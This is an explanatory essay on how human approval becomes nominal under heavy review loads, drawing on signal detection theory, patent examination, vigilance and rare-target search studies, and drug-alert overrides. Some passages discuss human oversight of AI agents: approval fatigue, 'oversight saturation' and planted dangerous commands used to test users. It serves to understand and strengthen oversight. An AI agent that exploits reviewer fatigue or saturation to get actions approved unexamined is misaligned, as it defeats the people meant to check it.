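# Rubber-stamping: how approval becomes nominal when reviewers have too much to review

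## What an approval is worth when there is less time for each item

Rubber-stamping means approving documents, requests or actions without the examination that approval implies. Many institutions require a person to approve every item before it takes effect. Judges sign search warrants, patent examiners allow or reject applications, and programmers accept or refuse changes to shared code. Users of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps such as running commands or editing files, make a similar decision when an agent's next action needs permission. As the number of items per reviewer rises, reviewers can go on approving items they no longer examine.

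The obvious purpose of approving items one by one is to stop bad ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that somebody has to judge an AI agent's actions while it is working, because its mistakes can be serious or irreversible and developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions beforehand.

Approval also assigns responsibility, because it puts a name to the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a person who reviewed 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing AI agent and approved a set of faulty account freezes. Under European and Indian data protection law, the company is accountable for those freezes even though the reviewer approved them. The reviewer becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure they had neither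 the authority nor the information to prevent.

The possibility of refusal can also deter people from submitting careless work. According to *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026), noisier scientific peer review encourages authors to send in weaker papers, which adds to the load and makes reviewing noisier still. Where deterrence works well, a reviewer may rarely refuse anything. The essay *Rubber stamp errors* describes two kinds of rubber stamp that approve nearly everything, a "powerful" one, where the possibility of refusal constrains the submitter, and a "powerless" one, where the submitter in fact decides.

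An approval is nominal when the approved item is almost as likely to be bad as an unreviewed one, because the reviewer approves bad items nearly as often as good ones. Even a conscientious reviewer can give nominal approvals if her screen omits the facts that matter. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. Time is the easiest of these to measure.

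### Bags at an airport scanner

A security screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag and either passes or stops the bag. The prevalence is the share of bags that contain a threat. The detection rate is the share of those bags that the screener stops. A false alarm is a harmless bag that she stops.

Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, explains why these quantities move together. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short primer. Each image contains some evidence that the bag is dangerous. Images of dangerous bags contain more on average, but the distributions for dangerous and safe bags overlap, so no rule sorts them perfectly. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, which reflects how well the screener can tell dangerous bags from safe ones. The criterion is the amount of evidence she requires before she calls a bag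 dangerous.

Suppose both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of one unit, their averages lie two units apart, and the screener puts her criterion midway. She stops 84% of dangerous bags and 16% of harmless ones. If her sensitivity halves and the criterion stays midway, detection falls to 69% and false alarms rise to 31%. A colleague whose sensitivity is still two units, but who demands half a unit more evidence than the midpoint, also detects 69%, with false alarms on only 7% of harmless bags. Someone who counted only detections would think the two screeners equally good, and Skinner and Giesbrecht criticize much research on sustained attention for this mistake. The remedies also differ, since instructions and rewards can shift a criterion, while poor sensitivity calls for better images or more training.

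Training does have that effect. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, gave 416 airport screeners 40 X-ray images, half of which contained an improvised bomb. Screeners who had completed a computer course, on average 88 sessions of 20 minutes, were much more sensitive than the others and took 5.7 seconds on average to identify a bomb, against 9.1. (The researchers multiplied their detection figures by an undisclosed constant for security reasons, so only the comparison means anything.)

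If a reviewer rejects a share *d* of bad items and a share *f* of good ones, an approval multiplies the odds that the item is bad by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). The closer this multiplier is to 1, the more nominal the approval. It is 0.45 for the screener with reduced sensitivity and 0.33 for her stricter colleague. For a reviewer who rejects one item in ten at random, *d* and *f* are both 10% and the multiplier is exactly 1, so the approvals are worthless even though the reviewer looks fairly strict.

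### A reviewer with six hours and a growing pile

The following model is illustrative, and its round numbers are not estimates for any real workplace. A reviewer has *T* = 360 minutes a day and divides them equally among *N* items, so each gets *t* = *T*/*N* minutes. One item in a hundred is bad. The reviewer catches a bad item with probability 1 − exp(−*t*/5) and never rejects a good one.

The exponential form assumes that each further moment of looking has the same chance of turning up the flaw, so the chance that the flaw is still hidden shrinks by a constant factor per minute. The form comes from Koopman's search theory, and *Comparison of Innovative Strategies for the Coverage Problem* (2025), a paper on underwater robots, calls it a fundamental framework in the literature on optimal search. Ghylin and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to each baggage screener's detections over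 time, and it explained about 80% of the variation on average.

| Items per day | Time per item | Detection rate | Bad items caught per day | Bad items missed per day | Approval rate | Chance that an approved item is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 minutes | 83% | 0.33 | 0.07 | 99.2% | 0.17% |
| 400 | 54 seconds | 16% | 0.66 | 3.3 | 99.8% | 0.84% |
| 4,000 | 5.4 seconds | under 2% | 0.71 | 39 | 99.98% | 0.98% |

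As volume grows, the number of bad items caught levels off at about 0.72 a day. When *t* is short, 1 − exp(−*t*/5) is close to *t*/5, so the daily catch is close to *N* × 0.01 × 360/(5*N*), and the *N* cancels. The remaining bad items are approved. A hundredfold rise in volume roughly doubles the catch and multiplies the misses by nearly 600.

Supervisors normally see only the errors that reviewers catch. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions that take submissions from anyone, such as patent offices and courts, respond to the errors they detect, while the undetected ones grow with volume. On the figures above, a manager would see a reviewer rejecting twice as many items per day as before and might well conclude that the checks had become stricter. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when AI agents produce more than people can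 review, and warns that this state can persist long before any particular failure gets through.

The approval rate is no better as a guide. With no false alarms it equals 1 − 0.01*d*, so it ranges only from 99% for a perfect reviewer to 100% for a script that approves everything. When detection falls from 83% to under 2%, the approval rate rises by less than one percentage point.

Each approval is worth less when the reviewer has more items to review. Before review, any item has a 1% chance of being bad. At 40 items a day, the reviewer approves 99.2% of all items, and 0.165% of all items are both bad and approved. An approved item therefore has a 0.17% chance of being bad, about a sixth of the risk before review. At 400 items a day, the chance is 0.84%. At 4,000, it is almost the same as before review, so the approvals are nominal. The reviewer of 300 loan proposals, with the same six hours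 and the same skill, would have 72 seconds for each and would catch about a fifth of the bad ones.

Approval rates are more informative where bad items are common. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual American patent examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the hours allotted per application by roughly 10 to 15%. From the lowest to the highest grade compared, the time falls by about half and the grant rate rises by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, after accounting for years of experience. Examiners were granting about two-thirds of applications to begin with, which left room for the rate to rise. The law requires examiners to grant a patent unless they can give a reason for rejecting it, so having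 less time leads to extra approvals rather than random errors. The reviewer in the model likewise approves anything she finds no fault with.

Naito writes the limit on review as an inequality: the number of submissions times the reviewer time each one needs must not exceed the time available. If each item needs nine minutes, 360 minutes cover 40 items. He describes the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. In the model here, the reviewer still catches 59% of the bad items at 80 items a day. The catch rate falls gradually, with no sudden drop after 40 items, which may be one reason organisations gradually exceed the limit without noticing.

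Adding reviewers improves detection slowly. A second reviewer for the 400 items raises it from 16% to 30%, and getting back to 83% takes ten reviewers. The gain is also temporary if the load keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity once postpones the overload by 2.6 years. If a single reviewer instead picked 40 of the 400 items at random and read only those properly, she would catch 0.33 bad items a day, compared with 0.66 if she spread her time evenly over all 400, although she would at least know which 40 approvals were based on a proper reading.

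The model is too optimistic in some respects. Its reviewer finds every flaw if given enough time, whereas Ghylin and colleagues describe inspection curves that flatten out, because some flaws do not show in the image however long anyone looks. They also separate search time from the other time spent on an item. If opening an item and recording a decision took one minute, the reviewer with 400 items would have no time left to search. The model also keeps prevalence at 1%, even when submitters could notice that almost everything passes. And its reviewer never gets tired or bored and treats the last item of the day like the first, so her approvals become nominal only because she has too little time for each item.

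### Causes that more time would not cure

Real reviewers do tire. The longer people watch for occasional signals, the fewer they detect. This effect is called the vigilance decrement, and Klein and Feltmate (2025) review some 75 years of research on it in *The vigilance decrement*. Bad items may also be harder to catch when they are rare. Psychologists have described a low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The model leaves this effect out and treats a bad item as equally easy to catch whether it is one in ten or one in a thousand.

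Repetition may also make reviewers less careful, even when each request is easy to answer. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users of AI agents approve prompt after prompt to keep the agent moving and stop paying close attention to what they approve. A similar effect with warnings is called alert fatigue. People who receive many warnings, especially uninformative ones, respond to them less.

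Trust in the submitter can make it rational for a reviewer not to look. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) models a superior who has the right to decide and a subordinate who proposes projects. With probability *E*, which rises with her effort, the superior informs herself and picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. Otherwise she relies on the subordinate, who is informed with probability *e* and proposes his own favourite, worth α*B* to her on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. Before subtracting her effort, her expected gain is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, so a little more effort raises it in proportion to *B*(1 − *e*α). The more diligent and like-minded the subordinate, the less she gains by informing herself. A superior who has learned nothing does best to accept the proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse.

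Overloaded reviewers approve out of trust more often, and Aghion and Tirole note that an overloaded superior endorses many poor projects. They also find a benefit, since subordinates show more initiative when they expect less interference. But an approval given out of trust adds nothing to what the superior already believed about the submitter. If the subordinate's interests shift, or an AI agent behaves differently on an unfamiliar task, the approvals will look the same as before.

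Some approval procedures never involved reading. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the annual report or the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. By then the decision has in effect been made. More time would change little for these reviewers, or for an office where the signature serves only to complete a file.

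### Evidence that separates real from nominal review

Since approval rates cannot settle the matter, the most direct method is to plant known bad items among the real ones and count how many the reviewer stops. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes a well-known variant. Researchers asked 24 experienced radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules and inserted into the last scan an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of them did not report it. The result shows that people working hard to find one kind of fault can miss a glaring fault of another kind, so it is not evidence that the radiologists were rubber-stamping. It also means that planted errors have to resemble the errors the review exists to stop. Researchers have since tested users of AI coding agents in a similar way, by planting dangerous commands.

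Time per item is easier to collect, because software often records it. It is most useful when it is too short for a real review, such as ten seconds for a forty-page affidavit. Longer times prove less, because a reviewer can look at something without noticing it. Eye-tracking showed that 12 of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. Workload figures have the same limits, though they can point to problems. Brady cites a finding that error rates in reports on body CT scans rise substantially once a radiologist handles more than 20 cases a day.

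The closest measure of an approval's worth is how the approved items turn out. Frakes and Wasserman could not have a court rule on every extra patent, so they checked whether the same inventors also obtained protection from the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application. Inventors whose American patents came from examiners with less time succeeded abroad less often, so it is hard to argue that the hurried examiners had merely become more efficient at recognising good applications. Such evidence usually arrives late, however, and is available only when somebody has examined the same items more carefully.

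When the number of items can't be reduced, designers can limit the harm that a missed one does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that oversight of every action is already "showing strain", according to the industry's own evidence. It gives the example of Operator, an OpenAI agent that asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences but declines some high-risk operations altogether. Narrow delegation means giving an AI system a bounded task with limited permissions instead of an open-ended goal. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit the files in one folder and run the tests there, but have no access to the network, payments or anything outside that folder.

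## Laboratory experiments on watching and searching for rare targets

The reviewer in the six-hour model never tired, and she found flaws equally easily whether they were common or rare. Psychologists have tested both assumptions for decades. In vigilance experiments, people watch a long stream of brief events and report an occasional signal. In visual search experiments, they look through a series of still images for a target that is usually absent. The two kinds of experiment concern different failures and differ in how well they apply to paperwork and code.

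### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he studied the operators' working conditions and then imitated them in a laboratory. Observers watched a thin line move in regular steps around a plain white background, like the hand of a clock. Now and then the line jumped two steps instead of one, and the observer had to report it. Over a two-hour watch, detections fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

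Mackworth found a similar decline when people listened for sounds. According to Klein and Feltmate's summary, he could reduce or eliminate the decline by giving observers a half-hour break, interrupting them with something as small as a telephone call, or telling them how they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about why. On one account, watching uses up a limited mental resource that only rest restores. That would explain why a break helps, but hardly why a telephone call or a score does. On another account, the resource stays available, but people gradually turn it to other things, such as daydreams, because watching is tedious and unrewarding. Feedback could then help by showing people lapses they may not have noticed. An appeal to pay attention doesn't give them that information, and someone who believes she is already paying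 attention has little reason to change.

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, designed an experiment to distinguish between the two accounts. Students saw a character for 40 milliseconds about once a second and pressed a key only if it was a zero, not a D or a backward D. One character in six was a zero. After every 90 characters, the students had a ten-second pause in which one group read its accuracy score and the other read only that the block had ended. Both groups had the same rest, so under the first account their performance should decline at the same rate.

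Feedback reduced the decline in sensitivity in two experiments but not in a third. Among 595 students who worked for nine minutes, sensitivity fell by a standardised 0.60 between the first and last blocks without feedback, and hardly changed with it. Part of this difference arose because the feedback group improved sharply after seeing their first score. From the second block onwards both groups declined, by 0.50 without feedback and 0.27 with it. In an 18-minute version with 99 students, the falls were 1.09 and 0.40. Feedback had no effect in the third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university. These students performed better from the start and scored higher on reasoning tests, and a further analysis suggested that feedback mainly helps people with lower scores. But the researchers ran that analysis only after seeing the third result, and the third experiment also took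 place in a different laboratory, so this explanation still needs to be tested separately.

### Seventy-five years of argument about what declines

Mackworth counted detections, which can fall for several reasons. Suppose an airport screener starts out stopping 84% of dangerous bags and 16% of harmless ones. Each of the changes below would lower her detection rate to 63%.

| What changes | Dangerous bags stopped | Harmless bags stopped | What might help |
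|---|---|---|---|
| Her sensitivity falls by two-thirds | 63% | 37% | Clearer images, a slower stream |
| She demands two-thirds of a unit more evidence | 63% | 5% | Instructions, rewards, a reason to expect more threats |
| She fails to look at a quarter of the bags | 63% | 12% | Breaks, interruptions, shorter shifts |

The wrong remedy can do harm. If a screener can no longer tell dangerous bags from harmless ones and her manager rewards her for stopping more bags, she will stop many more harmless ones. A sharper image will not help if she is not looking at the bags.

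Klein and Feltmate trace the argument over these explanations to a 1961 symposium, where the British psychologist Donald Broadbent drew the two overlapping distributions on a blackboard. He suspected that people on watch became stricter about reporting a signal rather than less sensitive to it. In 1963 he and Margaret Gregory published experiments that supported him, although detections had not fallen in their study, so there was no decrement to explain. The same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported that sensitivity did fall during a watch in which observers had to notice a brief pause in a smoothly moving clock hand. It fell even in a version that forced observers to choose between alternatives, so that a reluctance to say "yes" could not affect the result. Jerison and Pickett proposed that the observer sometimes decides not to attend to the display.

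In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman argued that sensitivity declined only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. He tested this with listeners who heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Those listening for a tone inside a burst of noise kept their sensitivity at both speeds, while those listening for a tone slightly louder than usual lost sensitivity only at the faster speed. Detections and false alarms fell in all the groups, which suggests that listeners adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. See and colleagues later pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had declined in the great majority, including many kinds of task where Parasuraman's rule predicted no decline.

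Thomson and colleagues replied that much of this decline could come from the way researchers calculate sensitivity. Suppose an observer's true sensitivity is four units and she starts with her criterion midway, so she detects 98% of signals and has false alarms on 2% of harmless events. If she then becomes one unit stricter, she detects 84% of signals and has false alarms on about one in 740 harmless events. In a block with 75 harmless events, she will probably have none. The formula can't handle a rate of zero, so researchers substitute a small number such as 1%, which gives her a calculated sensitivity of 3.3 instead of 4. To avoid this problem, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals and mixed in the names of other animals, which tempted them into more false alarms. When the researchers compared only these two kinds of word, people still became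 stricter over time but no less sensitive.

Lapses produce a similar illusion. The standard formulas, applied to the last row of the table, make it seem that the screener has lost a quarter of her sensitivity and become stricter, although she judged every bag she looked at as before. McCarley and Yamani therefore varied the strength of the signal. Anyone who is looking should detect the strongest signals, so missing those reveals lapses. They found evidence of lower sensitivity, stricter judgment and more lapses, but when other researchers applied the method to a larger set of data, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. The title of a later study by McCarley, Yamani and three others reports changes in bias, lapses and guessing "but not sensitivity". Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) cite that study in their editorial, *Advances in vigilance research*.

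The recent evidence favours a stricter criterion and lapses, though Klein and Feltmate think people may still lose sensitivity in some tasks. Lapses would help explain why Mackworth's remedies worked, since a telephone call can bring back someone whose mind has wandered. The stricter criterion may have little to do with tiredness. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies which suggests that people begin a watch expecting more signals than they will get, then say "yes" less often until their answers match the rate at which signals appear. If so, part of the vigilance decrement comes from people learning that signals are rare.

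### Missing what seldom appears

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual attention at Harvard Medical School, and his colleagues measured how a target's rarity affects how often people miss it. Volunteers searched for tools in images of cluttered, overlapping objects that resembled X-rays of luggage. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) report in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* that misses rose from 7% to 30% when Wolfe's team cut the share of images containing a tool from 50% to 1%. Each image stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered, so a time limit did not cause the misses.

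A 30% miss rate is poor, but rarity alone did not make approval nominal, at least in this experiment. If false alarms are negligible, an image that a volunteer clears at 1% prevalence has about a 0.3% chance of containing a target, less than a third of the chance before anyone looked. However, a detection rate measured on a test with many bad items will overstate the share a reviewer catches when bad items are scarce.

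Experts show the effect too. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes an experiment with 100 mammograms, half of which showed a cancer. Radiologists read them once as a test set. The researchers also slipped the same cases into a hospital's normal workload over many months, where only three or four women in every thousand would be expected to have cancer. In the clinic, radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers, more than twice the rate in the test, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. Wolfe suggests that rarity might account for half of the errors in breast screening. The comparison between test and clinic is less clean than the one with volunteers, because the two differ in more than prevalence.

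Researchers have proposed three mechanisms to explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Searchers may give up sooner, before they look at the part of the image that contains the target. They may also want more evidence before they call a suspicious object a target. Finally, their attention may be less well guided. Someone who expects to find a knife looks first at things shaped and coloured like knives, and this tendency weakens when knives are rare.

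Eye-tracking can help tell these apart by showing whether a searcher never looked at the target or looked at it and moved on. Both mistakes become more common when targets are rare. According to Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects, reach the target later and more often fail to recognise it once they have looked at it. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most of the misses to incomplete search.

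Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low target prevalence (1% to 30%) and one near 50%. Rarity made people much stricter about reporting a target, with a standardised criterion shift of 1.80, and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The direction of the shift is hard to doubt, but its size is probably an overestimate. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that weak results have gone unpublished, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The criterion was also calculated only from final answers, so a searcher who gives up early can look much like one who demands more proof.

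The shift was larger, by about 0.97, in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. This seems to contradict the vigilance experiments, in which feedback helped. The content of the feedback may explain the difference. When one image in a hundred contains a target, almost all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. They can judge their performance better from a score at the end of a block. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of end-of-block feedback on the criterion, though all their estimates for it came from one publication.

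Few people who approve things for a living learn immediately whether each decision was right. Caruso and colleagues therefore think laboratory studies may overstate the effect of rarity in many workplaces. Wolfe's radiologists are a reason for caution about this conclusion, because they got only partial feedback in the clinic and still missed far more cancers there.

### Attempts to make people find more

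Making people slow down has worked poorly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists a forced delay before answering among the remedies that failed to eliminate the effect. Caruso and colleagues cite a study by Rich and colleagues as evidence that delays can reduce the shift in criterion, but Kunar and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that delays do little. Showing searchers which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not help either. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets.

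The evidence on using two searchers is mixed. In principle, two should miss far fewer targets than one. *Errors in visual search* concludes that people miss clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, and if two people each miss 30% of targets independently, only 9% of targets will be missed by both. Kunar and colleagues say that double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect in two sets of experiments, including one that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007. Becker and colleagues count those 2007 experiments as a failure. So does *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which adds that the two searchers worked together on the same task. People who work together may not make independent errors.

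Other researchers have tried to change what searchers expect or how much they care. Kunar and colleagues showed volunteers 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer, and gave some of them invented scores after each block. Volunteers told that they were missing about 40% of cancers, twice the usual share, then missed fewer than those given no feedback. But they also raised more false alarms and were no better at telling cancers from normal mammograms. Flattering scores had no effect. When the invented scores covered both misses and false alarms, false alarms still rose but misses did not fall. Signing a pledge to do one's best helped people find letters but not cancers. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers, so exhortation may help more in a search than it did in Mackworth's watch-keeping experiment.

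The most promising remedy is to plant known targets. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among shapes like the letter L. Each student worked through 250 real images, 10% of which contained a T, once without help and once with 50 extra images that came with feedback, a red circle showing where the T had been. About half the students saw the extra images in a single block, and half of those images contained a T. The other students saw the extra images scattered among the real ones, and all of the extra images contained a T. Both methods raised detection on the real images and left false alarms below about 2%. Students also took longer to decide there was no T, 3.0 seconds on average instead of 2.8.

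The next experiment tested whether the benefit of planting one letter extends to another. Another 160 students searched for either a T or an O in 150 real images, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 planted targets were Ts and how many were Os. The gain was largest for a letter that made up all the planted targets, smaller for one that made up only some of them, and absent for one that was never planted.

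An eye-tracking experiment then suggested why planted targets help. With them, 32 students found 75.6% of the real targets, up from 68.0%, but looked at no more objects before giving up. They looked first at objects that resembled the letter planted most often, and the share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. In a last experiment, the planted images helped even without feedback, but only for the letter planted more often. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making a particular kind of target seem more common. This takes many planted images, enough in the first experiment to raise the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%.

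It is less certain whether planting targets also raises false alarms. Letters are easy to tell apart, so Becker's students had few chances to make that mistake. In Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments with baggage images, bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also raised false alarms.

Airports already use software called Threat Image Projection on a large scale to insert fictitious guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Donnelly and colleagues mention one study of screeners at work in which 4% of the bags contained such an image, far above the rate of real threats. According to Becker and colleagues, one investigation found higher detection in airports that had adopted the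 system than in others, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a system early may differ from the rest in other ways, and American performance data are secret, so outsiders can't easily check how much the planted images contribute.

### Documents and code

Mackworth's curve is a weak guide to how well someone detects faults while reading contracts all afternoon. His signal lasted only an instant, so an observer who looked away missed it, whereas a faulty clause stays on the page. In 1971 Broadbent concluded from the evidence of the time that detections do not decline during a watch if the signals persist. Kunar and colleagues cite later research suggesting that radiologists may show no vigilance decrement when they read mammograms in a clinic. Readers who set their own pace can go back after a lapse and lose only time, unless a quota or a queue makes them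 move on. A claim that detection falls over a long coding session would therefore need its own evidence.

The low-prevalence effect carries over better to reviewing, since searchers in those experiments, like reviewers, decide for themselves when they have seen enough. A programmer who has found nothing wrong in the last hundred changes has the same reason to stop early on the next. Reading also produces some of the same errors as searching. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) includes a repeated word in a carefully proofread email among its examples of things people look at and fail to see. That example is an analogy, and it doesn't show how often a lawyer or a programmer would miss a rare fault.

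The largest difference between these experiments and real review is that a bad document has no fixed appearance. A student looking for a T knows its shape, but a reviewer looking for a security flaw in code may have to notice a missing line. People searching for a broad category are likely to do worse than people searching for one specific thing. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* reports that targets defined only by category were easier to miss. Donnelly and colleagues describe a similar problem with colour, in which people who had to look for two colours at once wasted time on objects that matched neither.

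Frequently finding minor faults may not help a reviewer notice serious ones. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that screeners benefit from also looking for other banned items, which turn up much more often than weapons. But Becker and colleagues point to experiments in which detection of a target depended on how common that target was, not on how common targets were overall. If Becker and colleagues are right, correcting untidy code all day does not make a programmer better at noticing the rare change that exposes customers' passwords.

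The same result limits the usefulness of planted errors in documents. Planting one kind of error would probably make reviewers better at finding that kind but no better at finding others. Becker and colleagues see the same difficulty at airports, where threats vary too much for frequent tests to cover them all. They think a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might make people better at finding weapons in general, but this would have to be tested with realistic images. Planting is also riskier outside an airport. A screener who misses a projected image of a gun lets nothing dangerous through, but if a reviewer approves a planted bug, someone has to make sure it never reaches customers.

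When "bad" is a matter of degree, rarity can instead make reviewers stricter. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items that varied along a continuum, one at a time and without feedback. As one category became rarer, people expanded it to include items they would earlier have left out. A reviewer of expense claims who seldom sees a fraudulent one might start to question ordinary dinners. She would then reject more claims but still approve a forged receipt that looked normal.

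In every search experiment described here, the target was somewhere in the image, but some faults can't be found by looking at the document under review. A sworn statement with the wrong loan balance looks exactly like one with the right balance, and the person signing it can find the error only by checking the balance against the loan records.

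## Drug and care alerts in American primary care

When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software automatically checks the order against the patient's allergies, age, kidney function and other medicines, and warns her if one of its rules applies. Some warnings are pop-ups, which she must answer before she can go on. Others are passive, such as a line of coloured text beside the order, and she can ignore them. Either way, she can change the order or override the warning, which means leaving the order as it was. In primary care, the software also shows reminders about recommended care, such as a flu vaccine or diabetes test that is due.

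To override a drug warning, a doctor has to approve her own order a second time. If she does this without reading the warning, the second approval is nominal. She is rejecting the software's advice, while a user with approval fatigue accepts an AI agent's proposal, but both click whatever lets them continue working. In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Van der Sijs (2009) recalls that when she was managing the introduction of a system at a Rotterdam hospital, doctors complained to her about its useless alerts and admitted that they often overrode them unread.

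### Overrides that were correct

Articles on alert fatigue often say that clinicians override 49–96% of drug alerts, a range from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and three colleagues. They found 17 publications, nine of which gave figures. The low end comes from allergy alerts at a Boston teaching hospital, where the override rate rose from about half to about three-quarters over five years. The high end comes from warnings of medium-severity drug interactions in Boston primary care. The range leaves out some lower figures in the review, such as 27% for serious overdose warnings at one hospital. Doctors there overrode 93% of low-level interaction warnings, so they evidently distinguished between some kinds of warning.

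Like an approval rate, an override rate doesn't show how carefully doctors read the alerts. Doctors may override an alert because the patient has taken the two drugs together for years, because they already plan to monitor the risk with blood tests, or because the recorded "allergy" is only a side effect. In the primary care study that the 96% comes from, reviewers who checked the patients' charts agreed with 95.6% of the overrides of valid alerts. But at a New York hospital, doctors overrode 48% of the warnings that had correctly identified a wrong dose for a patient with kidney disease. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reports on a study of 1,718 outpatient providers around Boston, who overrode 52% of about 157,000 alerts. Only 53% of those overrides were appropriate.

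More recent studies outside the United States have also compared overrides with patients' records. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse examined the records behind 382 passive alerts in a Seoul emergency department and judged only 28 of the alerts relevant to the patient. The doctors had responded appropriately to 353 alerts (92%), but overriding all 382 without reading them would have been the right response to 354.

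Doctors acted on 13 of the 28 relevant alerts and wrongly overrode the other 15. They followed at most 14 of the 354 irrelevant ones. About 4% of the orders that doctors kept despite an alert therefore needed a change, compared with 7% of all flagged orders. Their review was better than nominal, even though they overrode more than half of the relevant alerts. The numbers are small, the researchers chose alerts that doctors frequently override, and the study's reviewers often disagreed at first about whether a doctor's response was appropriate.

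Park and colleagues also found that software logs can make doctors seem more responsive than they are. The sample included 182 cases logged as accepted because the doctor had changed or withdrawn the flagged order. In at least 155 of them, the doctor prescribed the same thing to the same patient again within 48 hours.

Even alerts labelled severe may rarely call for a change. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists checked some of these overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of them. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for half of all the alerts.

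### Too many alerts at once, or the same alert too often

Researchers use the term alert fatigue for at least two mechanisms. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, call the first cognitive overload. A clinician receives so much information that she lacks the time or mental capacity to pick out the relevant alerts, and uninformative alerts make this harder. The second is desensitization, in which an alert becomes less effective as the clinician gets used to it.

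Under the overload hypothesis, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more uninformative alerts. Under the desensitization hypothesis, they should respond less to a new alert after its first months. A hospital could address overload by removing uninformative alerts, and desensitization by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

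Ancker and colleagues tested both hypotheses with records from a network of health centres in and around New York City. From January 2010 to June 2013, 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners received about 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician received more than 4,200 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them.

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative drop in the acceptance rate, after adjusting for other differences between clinicians and their patients. A clinician who accepted 25% of reminders would therefore be expected to accept 17.5% with one more per visit and about 12% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had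 already seen for the same patient that year. For the median clinician, 26% of reminders were repeats.

In these data, clinicians' responses depended on how many alerts they received in one visit and how many of those were redundant. The number of patients or visits per year had no detectable effect. A clinician with 2,000 visits a year and two reminders in each would therefore be expected to respond better than one with 700 visits and five reminders in each.

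Annual visits are a rough measure of workload, however. A part-time doctor may have half as many visits as a full-time colleague but no more time for each, and Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure. Their result is compatible with the evidence that American patent examiners grant more applications when they have less time for each. It suggests only that having many patients does not by itself make clinicians ignore reminders.

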